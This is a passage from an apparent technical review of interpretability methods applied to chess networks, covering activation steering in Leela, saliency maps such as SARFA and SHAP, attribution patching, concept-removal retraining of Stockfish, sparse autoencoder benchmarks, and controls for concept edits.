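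Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Terms that did this better also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. Three of the safety-related terms steered better than this relationship predicts, and the term for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most.

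This makes a simple preference for one type of move a less likely explanation. However, each term's score used only the move type it distinguished best, so a term that favours several kinds of forcing moves could still do better than predicted. A more direct test would use positions where the right move is a quiet defence and the tempting alternative is a check or a capture. Steering against caution should worsen Leela's performance there, and comparing how much different directions worsen it could help separate caution from a dislike of forcing moves.

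With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Leela may have partly computed these solutions without ever ranking them first, but the edit could also produce this result by simply favouring the kinds of moves that solve puzzles. Such moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions.

Higher puzzle scores don't necessarily mean better play, either. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, fine-tuned a newer Leela network without search. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points in games. The original network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. In such cases, as with moves A and B in the example, a small change in the relative scores can turn a failure into a success. No comparable ratings are available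 for Leela with steering, so it's unclear whether less caution would make it play better or worse overall.

Leela's training objective does not explain the forgotten puzzles. The policy head imitates a search, so it could have learned the wrong moves if the search had also chosen the quieter move. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the original self-play search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the correct move.

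The policy after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy was in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 7.3% of the solved ones. Some of this difference comes from how the puzzles were selected, since a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final policy gets it wrong.

The evidence for a late override is therefore strong, at least in the puzzles where cutting the look-ahead link removes the correct move from first place. Caution is a plausible explanation, and it also fits the mate in one that Lin and colleagues studied in another Leela network, where they attribute the mating move's low probability to an overvalued defensive consideration. But the change in move preferences that counteracts the override in the steering experiment could also counteract an override with a different cause. Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise account of how the network implements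 the caution.

### What search does to these errors

During a game, Leela's search can correct the policy head. At each step it explores the move with the highest value of

Q(m) + c · P(m) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(m))

where Q(m) is the average value found after the move so far, P(m) its policy probability, N(m) its number of visits and c a factor that grows slowly during the search. A low policy probability delays a good move's first visit. Once the search has tried the move, the value head evaluates the resulting position, usually well, and Q rises.

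Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on how many positions it could search. They also tried a version that took its policy from layer 13 but kept the normal value head. The table shows how often each version played the correct first move.

| Positions searched | Final policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
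| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

For these puzzles, the override mostly makes the search take longer. The last layer is still useful on other puzzles. On those that the full network solves in a single pass, the policy from layer 13 finds only 76.7% of the first moves, although a search of eight positions raises this to 98.6%.

Errors in the value head are harder for search to correct. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the self-play search did not rank the correct move first. In most of these, the value head had scored the position after the correct move as losing, so the search spent little time on that move. Search may therefore cancel the effect of an edit that changes the policy head's top move, but not the effect of one that makes the value head misjudge key positions.

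### Has anyone measured both heads?

No published chess study seems to edit one named concept and report the effects on separate policy and value heads. Jenner and colleagues measured both heads in Leela, but their patches did not isolate a concept. The pin study reports both a value and a recommended move, but the searchless transformer it uses has no separate heads. Lin and colleagues measured the effects of named features only on move probabilities.

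The steering experiment of Sandmann and colleagues would be easy to extend to the value head. Layer 13, where they steered, comes before both heads, so every steered run already changes the value head's input, but the published results are puzzle solve rates.

Recording the value head's output in the same runs would help test the caution hypothesis. If the edit makes Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, the predicted chance of winning should rise most in positions where those threats are serious. If that chance rises only as much as the shift in move probabilities predicts, or not at all, the edit probably changes Leela's move probabilities without changing how it evaluates those threats.

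## Saliency maps compared with interventions

A saliency map scores each piece or square by how much it mattered to a network's chosen move or evaluation. Such maps usually take less work to make than the edits described so far, and readers can easily mistake them for the same kind of evidence.

Some saliency maps come from removing a piece and running the network again. Others use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. A third kind displays a transformer's attention weights. Only piece removal is an intervention, and it changes the board rather than directly changing the activations.

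### SARFA

The best-known saliency method for chess is SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tested it mainly on the engine Stockfish. In the paper's main example, Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen, on d1, is irrelevant to the move.

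Removing the white queen would change the position's value enormously, so a map based on changes in value marks the queen as important. But losing the queen hurts all of White's moves about equally, so its presence doesn't explain why Stockfish prefers the bishop move. A map based on changes in all the move probabilities has a different problem. It marks Black's pawn on c6 as important because removing the pawn improves another move, Bb4, even though the bishop move remains as good as before.

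SARFA has one term for each problem. Let Q(s, a) be the expected result of move *a* in position *s*, let â be the chosen move, and let s′ be the position without the piece. The specificity term is the fall in the chosen move's share of a softmax over all moves:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

For relevance, SARFA takes a second softmax that leaves out the chosen move and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between its values after and before the removal. The two terms then combine in a harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low:

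K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The table works this out for an invented position with three moves, where A is the chosen move and Q is in pawns.

| Piece removed | Q for A, B, C | Fall in Q for A | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Queen, uninvolved in A | −6, −8, −8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight that makes A work | −2, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.87 |
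| Pawn that prevents B | 3, 4, 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

SARFA handles the queen and the knight well, but it still gives the pawn 0.59 even though move A is exactly as good without it. This happens because the specificity term compares A with the other moves, so it falls when one of them improves. The relevance term only partly corrects for this. The scores also depend on the units of Q. If Q were measured in hundredths of a pawn instead of pawns, the differences between moves would be a hundred times larger, and the softmax would give nearly all the probability to the best move.

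To evaluate the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that mattered to the correct move in 100 puzzles, and took the majority view. SARFA's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece outscores a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92% of the time. They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 72.4% with SARFA's maps, 56.7% with no map, and 40.8% and 24.6% with maps from two older methods. (The paper's text describes the last of these as slightly better than no map, which its own table contradicts.)

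These are good results for a teaching tool but weak evidence about what the engine relied on. The experts marked the pieces that make the move work. If an engine found the right move for a strange reason, an accurate map of its decision should highlight different pieces from the ones the experts marked. Stockfish also searches many moves ahead, so its maps reflect the search and the evaluation together, whereas most experiments in earlier sections examine a single pass through a network.

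### Later maps of pieces

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, explains the evaluation instead of the move. The method removes many different groups of pieces and gives each piece its average contribution, known as its Shapley value:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here *f* is White's chance of winning according to the engine, *n* is the number of pieces other than kings, and *S* runs over all groups of those pieces that leave out piece *i*. Both kings always stay on the board. The scores add up to the difference between the evaluation and 0.5, the value of a board with only the kings. In one position, a black rook restricted by pawns contributes 0.32 for Black, while White's freer rook contributes 0.56 for White.

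Spinnato points out that a piece's score is an average that includes many boards with most of the other pieces missing, so it is not the effect of removing the piece from the actual position. Some of those boards are illegal, in which case the program gives the move to the other side. If the board is still illegal, the program counts it as a draw. Part of a score can therefore come from changing whose turn it is.

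Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, avoid removing pieces one at a time because they argue that even a small change usually produces a very different position. They train a new network to copy an existing network's move probabilities, and a masking network to hide as much of the board as possible while keeping the copy accurate. The saliency map shows the probability that each piece stays visible. This method guarantees that a hidden piece supplied no direct information to the output.

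A piece can get a low score even when its position matters. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the king about to be mated got a low score. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the network could infer the king's square because the king and rook stood in a common arrangement. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its score rose. The map also describes the new copy, which learned to play from partly hidden boards and may work differently from the original network.

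### Why a piece is not a concept

In the earlier pin example, taking White's bishop off b5 in position A removes the pin, but it also removes a bishop's worth of material, the attack on Black's knight and the alignment with the king. A high score for b5 could come from any of these changes.

Removing the pinned knight is worse, because it leaves Black in check and makes two of Black's six legal moves, Kd7 and b6, illegal. SARFA compares only moves that are legal on both boards, so it would be left with four king moves. If Black had chosen b6, SARFA could not compare the chosen move across the two boards. Methods that remove pieces also cannot score a king.

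In Spinnato's example of a real pin, Black's pinned queen gets the lowest score on the board and the white bishop pinning it gets the second highest. A chess player can recognise the pin from these scores, but a queen about to be lost for another reason might also score low, so the map alone doesn't show that the engine's evaluation depends on the pin. Pálsson and Björnsson likewise argue in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that such methods are hard to apply to intricate concepts.

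Saliency maps that score only pieces also miss empty squares, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for studying look-ahead. In the knight sacrifice that Jenner and colleagues studied, SARFA could not have found that h4 was important, because the square is empty until the rook arrives.

Removing a piece and editing the activations are most likely to agree when the concept is the presence of that piece, as with the g2 pawn in the position that Lin and colleagues studied. No single removal corresponds to king safety or mobility.

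### Attention weights

A large attention weight means that information from one square could strongly influence another, but the information itself may be close to zero, or later layers may not use it.

In chess networks, many attention patterns depend more on the geometry of the board than on the position. Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in their transformer follow the moves of one kind of piece, even when no such piece is left on the board. Attention between c6 and the squares a knight's move away is therefore no evidence that the network has detected a knight.

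Monroe and colleagues split Maia-3's attention into a geometric part and a part computed from the contents of the squares, and measured both on 30,000 positions. The second part varied a lot between positions, but much less between receiving squares within a position. It may therefore indicate which squares stand out in a position, but it is less informative about which square the information is for.

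Large attention weights can also fall on uninformative parts of the input. *UniMaia* (2026) describes a chess network that takes written instructions. In most of its layers, the first token of the instructions received the largest weight for more than 90% of prompts. The same pattern, known as an attention sink, occurs in language models and usually has little to do with what the first token means.

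Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, directly compared attention with piece removal. They fine-tuned an image generator and a video generator to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. In puzzles where the player can win an enemy piece, they measured how much attention that piece received, relative to chance, and how much the strength of the chosen move fell when they removed that piece.

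| Model | Attention: winnable piece | Attention: other pieces | Effect of removal: winnable piece | Effect of removal: other enemy piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Image | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

For the video model, the attention map and the removals agree, and the difference in attention remains after controlling for which squares hold pieces and which ones the move uses. The two methods disagree for the image model. It depends on the winnable piece at least as strongly as the video model does, but the small difference in its attention was already there before any training on chess. Attention to the area around the enemy king distinguished mating puzzles from the others in the video model but not in the image model.

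The removal results are less impressive than they look if the chosen move often captures the winnable piece, because removing the target of a capture is bound to weaken the move. They still show that someone with only the image model's attention map could easily have concluded that the model ignores the right piece.

Attention maps are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Jenner and colleagues used them this way in Leela, setting a single attention weight to zero to test whether the move depended on it.

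### Gradients as an estimate of patching

A gradient with respect to the board measures the effect of making a piece very slightly less present, which is impossible on a real board. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a path from an empty or neutral input to the actual one, but the inputs between those two also contain partially present pieces.

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested several kinds of saliency map on a network that plays Breakthrough, a board game simpler than chess in which the first player to reach the far row wins. One test was to remove the pieces a map ranked least important, one by one, and replay the game after each removal to check whether the player kept the advantage. Methods that use the network's internals, such as gradients, had shortcomings compared with methods that use only its outputs.

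Gradients with respect to activations are easier to justify, because they estimate the effect of a real patch. If *a* is the vector at one square after one layer, and δ the difference between the corrupted vector and *a*, then activation patching measures

Δ = y(a + δ) − y(a)

while its approximation, attribution patching, computes

Δ̂ = ∇y(a) · δ

The second formula assumes that the output changes linearly from *a* to *a* + δ. This assumption lets it estimate the effects of all the patches with only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

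The gradient approximation can fail badly in a chess network's value head. AlphaZero's value head passes its final number through the function tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. Suppose that number is 3 in a winning position, which gives a value of 0.995, and a patch lowers it to −1, which gives a value of −0.76. The true effect is −1.76, but the slope of tanh at 3 is only about 0.01, so the gradient estimate is −4 × 0.01, or about −0.04. Using the number before tanh as the output would fix this error, but other nonlinear functions throughout the network can cause similar ones.

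In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error in attribution patching's estimates for language models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the patch, so examining the patched component alone doesn't reveal it.

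Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they were about twice the true effects on average and only weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one robot-control model (r = 0.089). For one type of change to the instructions, the estimate was large and positive, but the true effect was negative.

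Missing a component is a bigger problem for screening than overestimating one, because nobody goes back to check the missed components. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of these misses. First, an attention weight near its maximum barely responds to a small change, although a full patch could redirect the attention. Second, a component's direct effect on the output can cancel its indirect effect through later layers, leaving a gradient near zero. Heads like Leela's L12H12, which often concentrate on one pair of squares, might be prone to the first problem, but there seems to be no published comparison of attribution and activation patching in a chess network.

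### Screening before an intervention

A cheap map is still useful for deciding where to intervene, as long as the experimenter also checks some of the places it ranks low. Zhang and Wang flag doubtful estimates with the score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This compares the leading error with the estimate itself. In the language model Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, while flagging 40% of all components.

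Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use part of the available computing time to run exact patches on a sample that includes both large and small estimates. They shift all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the sample, then use the remaining patches on the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the largest estimates.

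Patching every square at every layer of Leela takes 960 runs per position. This is feasible for a few hundred positions, so there is little reason to approximate the results with gradients. Gradient screening makes more sense for finer units, such as the roughly 1.5 million attention weights in Leela T82 or the 57,600 active features per position in BT4. The experimenter could estimate the effect of every unit with gradients, then patch or ablate the highest-ranked units to measure their effects exactly. Doing the same for a random sample of the rest would help estimate how many important units the screen missed.

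## Checking the methods where the answer is known

Researchers can measure the errors of attribution patching by comparing its results with those of exact patching, which gives the right answer. Probes and sparse autoencoders are harder to check because nobody has a list of the concepts that a network represents or uses. Chess provides part of such a list, so researchers also use it to test interpretability methods.

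### What chess makes measurable

Concepts in ordinary text are hard to label. In the blog post *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, Karvonen gives the example of "lead", which can be a metal or a verb, so a program that searches text for chemical elements will make mistakes. In chess, a short program can tell without error whether a knight is pinned. Programs can check whether a move is legal just as exactly, and strong engines judge moves better than any human expert.

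Matches measure playing strength. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points below the opponent should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player 30 points weaker should score about 45.7%. Such small differences are detectable because engines can play thousands of games.

Playing a game out can also test an explanation. In Breakthrough, Pálsson let a network play against itself, noted which piece won the game, and checked how much importance different saliency maps had assigned to that piece shortly before the win.

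All these answers are about the game, and the network's own algorithm is still unknown. The labels for graded concepts also depend on a formula that someone chose. Pálsson shows two positions where king safety is the most important factor in Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, which favours the attacker. Stockfish's neural network correctly rates the defender as slightly better. A probe trained on the hand-written king safety score might do badly on this network even if the network assessed king safety very well.

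### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson used matches to measure how much a concept matters to Stockfish's evaluation network. They trained the network from scratch on positions generated by Leela, but skipped every position that contained a given concept. They replaced the skipped positions with others that lacked the concept, so each network trained on batches of the same size. Each network took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card.

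They did this for six concepts. They avoided very common concepts, so that no version lost more than 14% of the available positions. They also chose concepts that can disappear again during a game, because otherwise the filter would have removed whole types of endgame.

Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

| Positions left out of training | Score | Elo loss |
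|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson made up the last concept and expected it to be irrelevant, so it works as a placebo. Its loss is not significantly different from zero, which suggests that leaving out an arbitrary set of positions does little harm. The loss for the bishop pair is about twice that for the knight pair, which fits standard chess advice.

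They seem to have trained only one network per concept. If so, the margins of error account for chance variation in the games but not in training, and two networks trained on identical data might differ by a few points. This would matter little for the queen or the bishop pair, but it would make the smaller losses less certain.

#### What the retrained networks learned

To see how the networks had changed, Pálsson and Björnsson approximated each one's evaluation by a weighted sum of the differences in material:

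evaluation ≈ w_P ΔP + w_N ΔN + w_B ΔB + w_R ΔR + w_Q ΔQ

Here ΔB is the difference in the number of bishops, and so on. Dividing w_Q by w_P gives the value of a queen in pawns.

The network trained without positions where only one side had a bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, while the one trained without the equivalent knight positions overvalued the second knight. Leaving out rook pairs had little effect on the value of the second rook. The opposite changes for bishops and knights are good evidence that retraining did more than make the networks generally worse.

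The result for queens is the most surprising. During retraining, the network never saw a position where only one side had a queen, yet it valued a queen at only about half a pawn less. It lost 31.6 Elo, far less than a network with no idea what a queen is worth would lose, so most of the knowledge remained. It may have learned the value from positions where both sides had a queen and one side had promoted another.

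### Do probe scores predict the Elo loss?

Pálsson and Björnsson then trained probes for the same six concepts on a million positions from Lichess games, using the activations after the second layer. They compared a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network with two hidden layers.

Queen advantage had the highest probe accuracy and the dark-square pawns the lowest, so accuracy gives some indication of how much Elo a concept is worth. But the bishop pair and the knight pair had almost identical accuracy, although one was worth 21.7 Elo and the other 10.0.

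They calculated how strongly the Elo loss correlated with three versions of the probe score:

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Minus accuracy on the retrained network | Minus accuracy on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the retrained network helped because that accuracy fell noticeably for the two most valuable concepts, queen advantage and the bishop pair, but stayed about the same for the others. A probe could still find a one-sided knight pair in a network that had never trained on one. Probes may therefore find this concept in the regular network mostly because the network represents where the pieces are.

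The usual baseline, an untrained network, was no help in ranking the concepts by importance.

These correlations are based on only six concepts. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69, and 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The intervals overlap too much to establish which score is better. The score with the highest correlation is also not very practical, because it requires retraining the network, and anyone who has done that can measure the Elo loss directly.

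#### A case where the linear probe was wrong

The preference for a neural probe has some independent support. Pálsson and Björnsson trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress a chess position, given as 768 zeros and ones, into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. The autoencoder reconstructed the input with 99.7% accuracy. Any information in the rebuilt position must have passed through the 32 numbers, so we know that they contain it.

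The probes tested whether White had a queen and whether the queen stood on its starting square. As training went on, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers levelled off and then fell, even though both facts could be decoded increasingly well or perfectly from the rebuilt position. The information was still there but had become harder to read linearly. The neural probe followed the true trend much better.

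This is a clear false negative for linear probes. It probably matters more for small networks like Stockfish's, which have to compress a lot, than for Leela, which has hundreds of numbers per square.

### Retraining and editing answer different questions

Retraining measures the value of a set of training positions, while editing the activations tests what an existing network does with its representation of a concept. Either method can produce a large effect when the other produces a small one.

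Suppose a network computes whether White has the bishop pair and, if so, adds 0.4 pawns to its evaluation. Erasing that information from the activations should lower the evaluation by 0.4 pawns when White has the pair. But a network retrained without positions where only one side has the bishop pair might still learn from other positions that two bishops work well together, and play almost as well. Retraining would then suggest that the concept hardly matters, even though the original network uses it constantly.

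The reverse can happen too. Positions with a one-sided knight pair may tend to have blocked pawn structures, so leaving them out could make the network worse at blocked positions in general. It would then lose Elo even if the regular network had no representation of knight pairs to edit. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed valuable correlated concepts.

The Elo loss also depends on how often a concept comes up and how well the search compensates for a bad evaluation. Even a serious misjudgement lowers Elo only slightly if it affects one game in fifty, or if a search 14 moves deep (counting each side's moves separately) usually reveals the problem.

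Pálsson and Björnsson call their method "amnesic-like" after amnesic probing, but they did not edit activations, so their results do not show whether the regular network uses any of the six concepts in the sense defined earlier. If erasing the bishop pair from the regular network's activations lowered the value of the second bishop by about as much as retraining did, the two results would support each other.

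### Chess as an answer key for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are even harder to check against known answers, because their features aren't specified in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen and eight coauthors, uses the chessboard to score them. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders each on Karvonen's 8-layer chess language model and on OthelloGPT, all on the activations after the sixth layer.

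The answer key for the chess board lists 768 properties, one for each combination of piece and square, such as "my knight is on f3". A second list covers strategic properties such as checks, forks and pins.

#### Coverage and board reconstruction

The first score, coverage, looks for a single feature that matches each property. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum. For each property, the program finds the feature and threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

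F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Coverage is the average of these best scores over all the properties.

The second score, board reconstruction, allows for features that cover only part of a property. On 1,000 games, the program finds every feature that indicates a property with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the property is present whenever at least one of those features is on, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

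The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose one feature responds to a knight on f3 only when a pawn is also on e4, and detects the knight with 95% precision and 30% recall. Its F1 score is 0.46, a low coverage score. But if other features respond to the knight in other formations, the features together may find it nearly every time, which would make the reconstruction score high. According to Karvonen's post, an earlier researcher who required both high precision and high recall from single features found good matches for only 33 of OthelloGPT's 192 square states.

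The best results for the board were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered much of the board without any labels, and the untrained model shows that this was mostly not an artefact of the scoring. They still missed information that a linear probe could find. (An appendix gives lower chess scores for the board, 0.41 and 0.67, without explaining the difference.)

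The scoring excludes pieces on their starting squares, which is essential because their positions can often be guessed from the move number. An autoencoder on the model's first layer, where probes find very little about the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction without those pieces, but 0.52 when they were included.

#### Strategic concepts

The results for strategic concepts are much weaker. This table gives the F1 score of a linear probe on the trained model, then the scores of the best single autoencoder feature on the trained and untrained models.

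| Concept | Linear probe | Best feature, trained | Best feature, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The perfect score for checks is easy to get, because the game record marks each check with a plus sign and the model only has to copy it. The bishop pair scores well even on the untrained model, probably because players tend to lose it as the game goes on, which makes the move number a good predictor.

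For pins, the best feature scores only slightly higher than the best one on an untrained model. Part of the untrained model's score may come from how F1 is calculated. If a share *p* of positions contains a concept, a feature that is always on scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.25 if one position in seven has a pin. The researchers still found features that indicate pins with high precision, including one for moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. Together these features gave a reconstruction score of only 0.20, so they miss most pins.

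An autoencoder can also score low because the model lacks the features being sought. The linear probe scored below 0.95 on six of the 15 kinds of property tested, including pins and forks, and the researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent these linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a supplied list can include concepts the model encodes poorly and omit features it does have. Karvonen acknowledges that the highest achievable coverage is unknown and that a faithful autoencoder might score well below 1.

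### What later work found

Karvonen and colleagues built these scores to compare training methods. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good by the usual measures, but the larger ones did better on the chess scores. Autoencoders trained with a new method called p-annealing also did better. This method gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training so that it comes closer to a count of the active features.

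The scores have been less useful for distinguishing newer types of sparse autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared its design with four others and found fairly similar best scores for all five. The designs may recover the board about equally well, or the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. It's hard to tell which without knowing the maximum possible score. Karvonen has since worked on *SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders trained on language models.

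Cao and colleagues checked their method against whether each move was legal under the rules of Othello, rather than against the state of the board. They measured how far OthelloGPT's activations moved from one turn to the next, and flagged a move as illegal if these distances became unusually short from that point on. The method scored a randomly chosen illegal move as more suspect than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time. This rose to about 75% when they measured the distances in the features of the best of eight types of autoencoder, though only some of the types did better than the raw activations. The result is a correlation, and they leave causal tests to future work.

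These scores all measure what a feature detects, not whether the model uses it. The failed autoencoder edits of Davis and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder could get a high coverage score and still be useless for editing. A causal version of the benchmark would ablate the best feature for each property and score whether the model's legal moves changed as they would if the board were altered in the same way.

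### Networks with a known algorithm

A stronger test would use a network for which researchers know how much each concept should affect the output. Chess has an obvious candidate. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Stockfish evaluated positions with a hand-written function from 2008 until a neural network became its main evaluation in 2020. Pálsson writes the old function as a weighted sum of concepts:

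evaluation = Σ w_i c_i(position)

(The real function calculates middlegame and endgame values separately and blends them.) A researcher could train a network to imitate this function on millions of positions. If an edit then changed concept *i* by an amount δ, the network's output should change by w_i δ, where w_i is the concept's weight in the function, so the researcher would not need to estimate the right effect from pairs of boards.

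The researcher could also set some weights to zero. If a network is trained on a version without the bishop-pair bonus, its output should not change when an experimenter edits the bishop pair, however well a probe can decode it. Training one network with the bonus and another without it would show how often a method falsely detects use of the concept and how often it misses real use. Kumar and colleagues tested erasure in a similar way on text classifiers.

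No published chess study seems to have done this. Even such a test would not show how the network computes the known function, because the same function can be implemented in many ways. The network might merge king safety with mobility in its activations and still produce the right total. An edit to king safety alone could then fail even though the output depends on king safety exactly as the formula requires.

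Outside chess, researchers have built transformers in which the intermediate steps are known too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two tools for building them. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so every component has a known function. These weights don't resemble those of a normally trained network, so InterpBench trains a second transformer to match the compiled one at each step and penalizes it if any other component contributes to the answer. The paper's benchmark has 84 such circuits, with 163 components labelled by function.

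The same kind of training could force a chess network to compute a pin at a chosen layer and use it in a chosen way. If activation patching or a concept edit failed to find such a pin, the method would clearly be at fault. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works on Leela, since a network built to keep its concepts separate may be easier to read.

### How far the results carry over

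Researchers disagree somewhat about how much we can learn about other networks from chess networks. McGrath and colleagues argued that human concepts are likely to appear in other networks if they appear in AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. Pálsson expects the lessons to apply widely because chess networks use general-purpose architectures, but warns that these methods mostly look for concepts people have already defined.

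Karvonen is more cautious, saying that lessons from board games may not transfer to language models and that researchers need to check whether they do. Karvonen does think chess is closer to language than Othello is, because humans played the games, the model has to combine several characters into one move, and some concepts are common while others are rare.

These arguments about methods and concepts don't extend to reading a network's goals. A chess network's designers choose its training objective, so finding the concept of a pin or a bishop pair inside it doesn't test whether the same method could find a goal that nobody specified.

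## Controls that a concept edit needs

Researchers rarely know in advance how an edit should affect a chess network, so they have to rule out other reasons it might have worked. Each control below addresses one of these reasons.

| Control | Rival explanation it rules out | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any disturbance of this size would do the same | Repeat the edit along many random directions of equal length |
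| Placebo concepts | A broader or correlated concept is responsible | Repeat the edit along the direction of a related concept |
| Shuffled labels, untrained network | The probe learned the concept itself | Retrain the probe on scrambled labels, and on a network with random weights |
| Side-effect checks | The edit also changed other concepts | Read other concepts with separate probes before and after the edit |
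| Range checks | The edited activations never occur in real play | Compare them with activations from real positions |
| Held-out choice of settings | The best of many strengths and layers won by luck | Choose the settings on some positions and test them on others |

### Why random directions are a weak control

Concept edits often have a much larger effect than edits along random directions. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), an edit along a language direction raised the Chinese share of a Qwen model's output to 99.4%, while random vectors of the same length raised it to only 2.7%.

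Beating random edits of the same length is weak evidence that a network uses a concept, because most directions in a large space have almost no effect on the output. For a small edit of fixed length, the change in output is proportional to the cosine between the edit and the output's gradient *g*. In *n* dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine with *g* of about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for the 768 numbers that Leela T82 keeps for each square. A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 therefore has more effect than about 99% of random directions, though it has a tenth of the largest possible effect. Directions for material, mobility or "White is winning" could all pass this test. Passing it shows that the output depends on the edited direction, but not which concept that direction represents.

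*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two language models with vectors meant to make them perform a particular task. In Llama, the task vector had an effect of 0.824, and four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random direction 0.175, but three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. Compared only with the random direction, the Qwen edit would have looked specific to its task.

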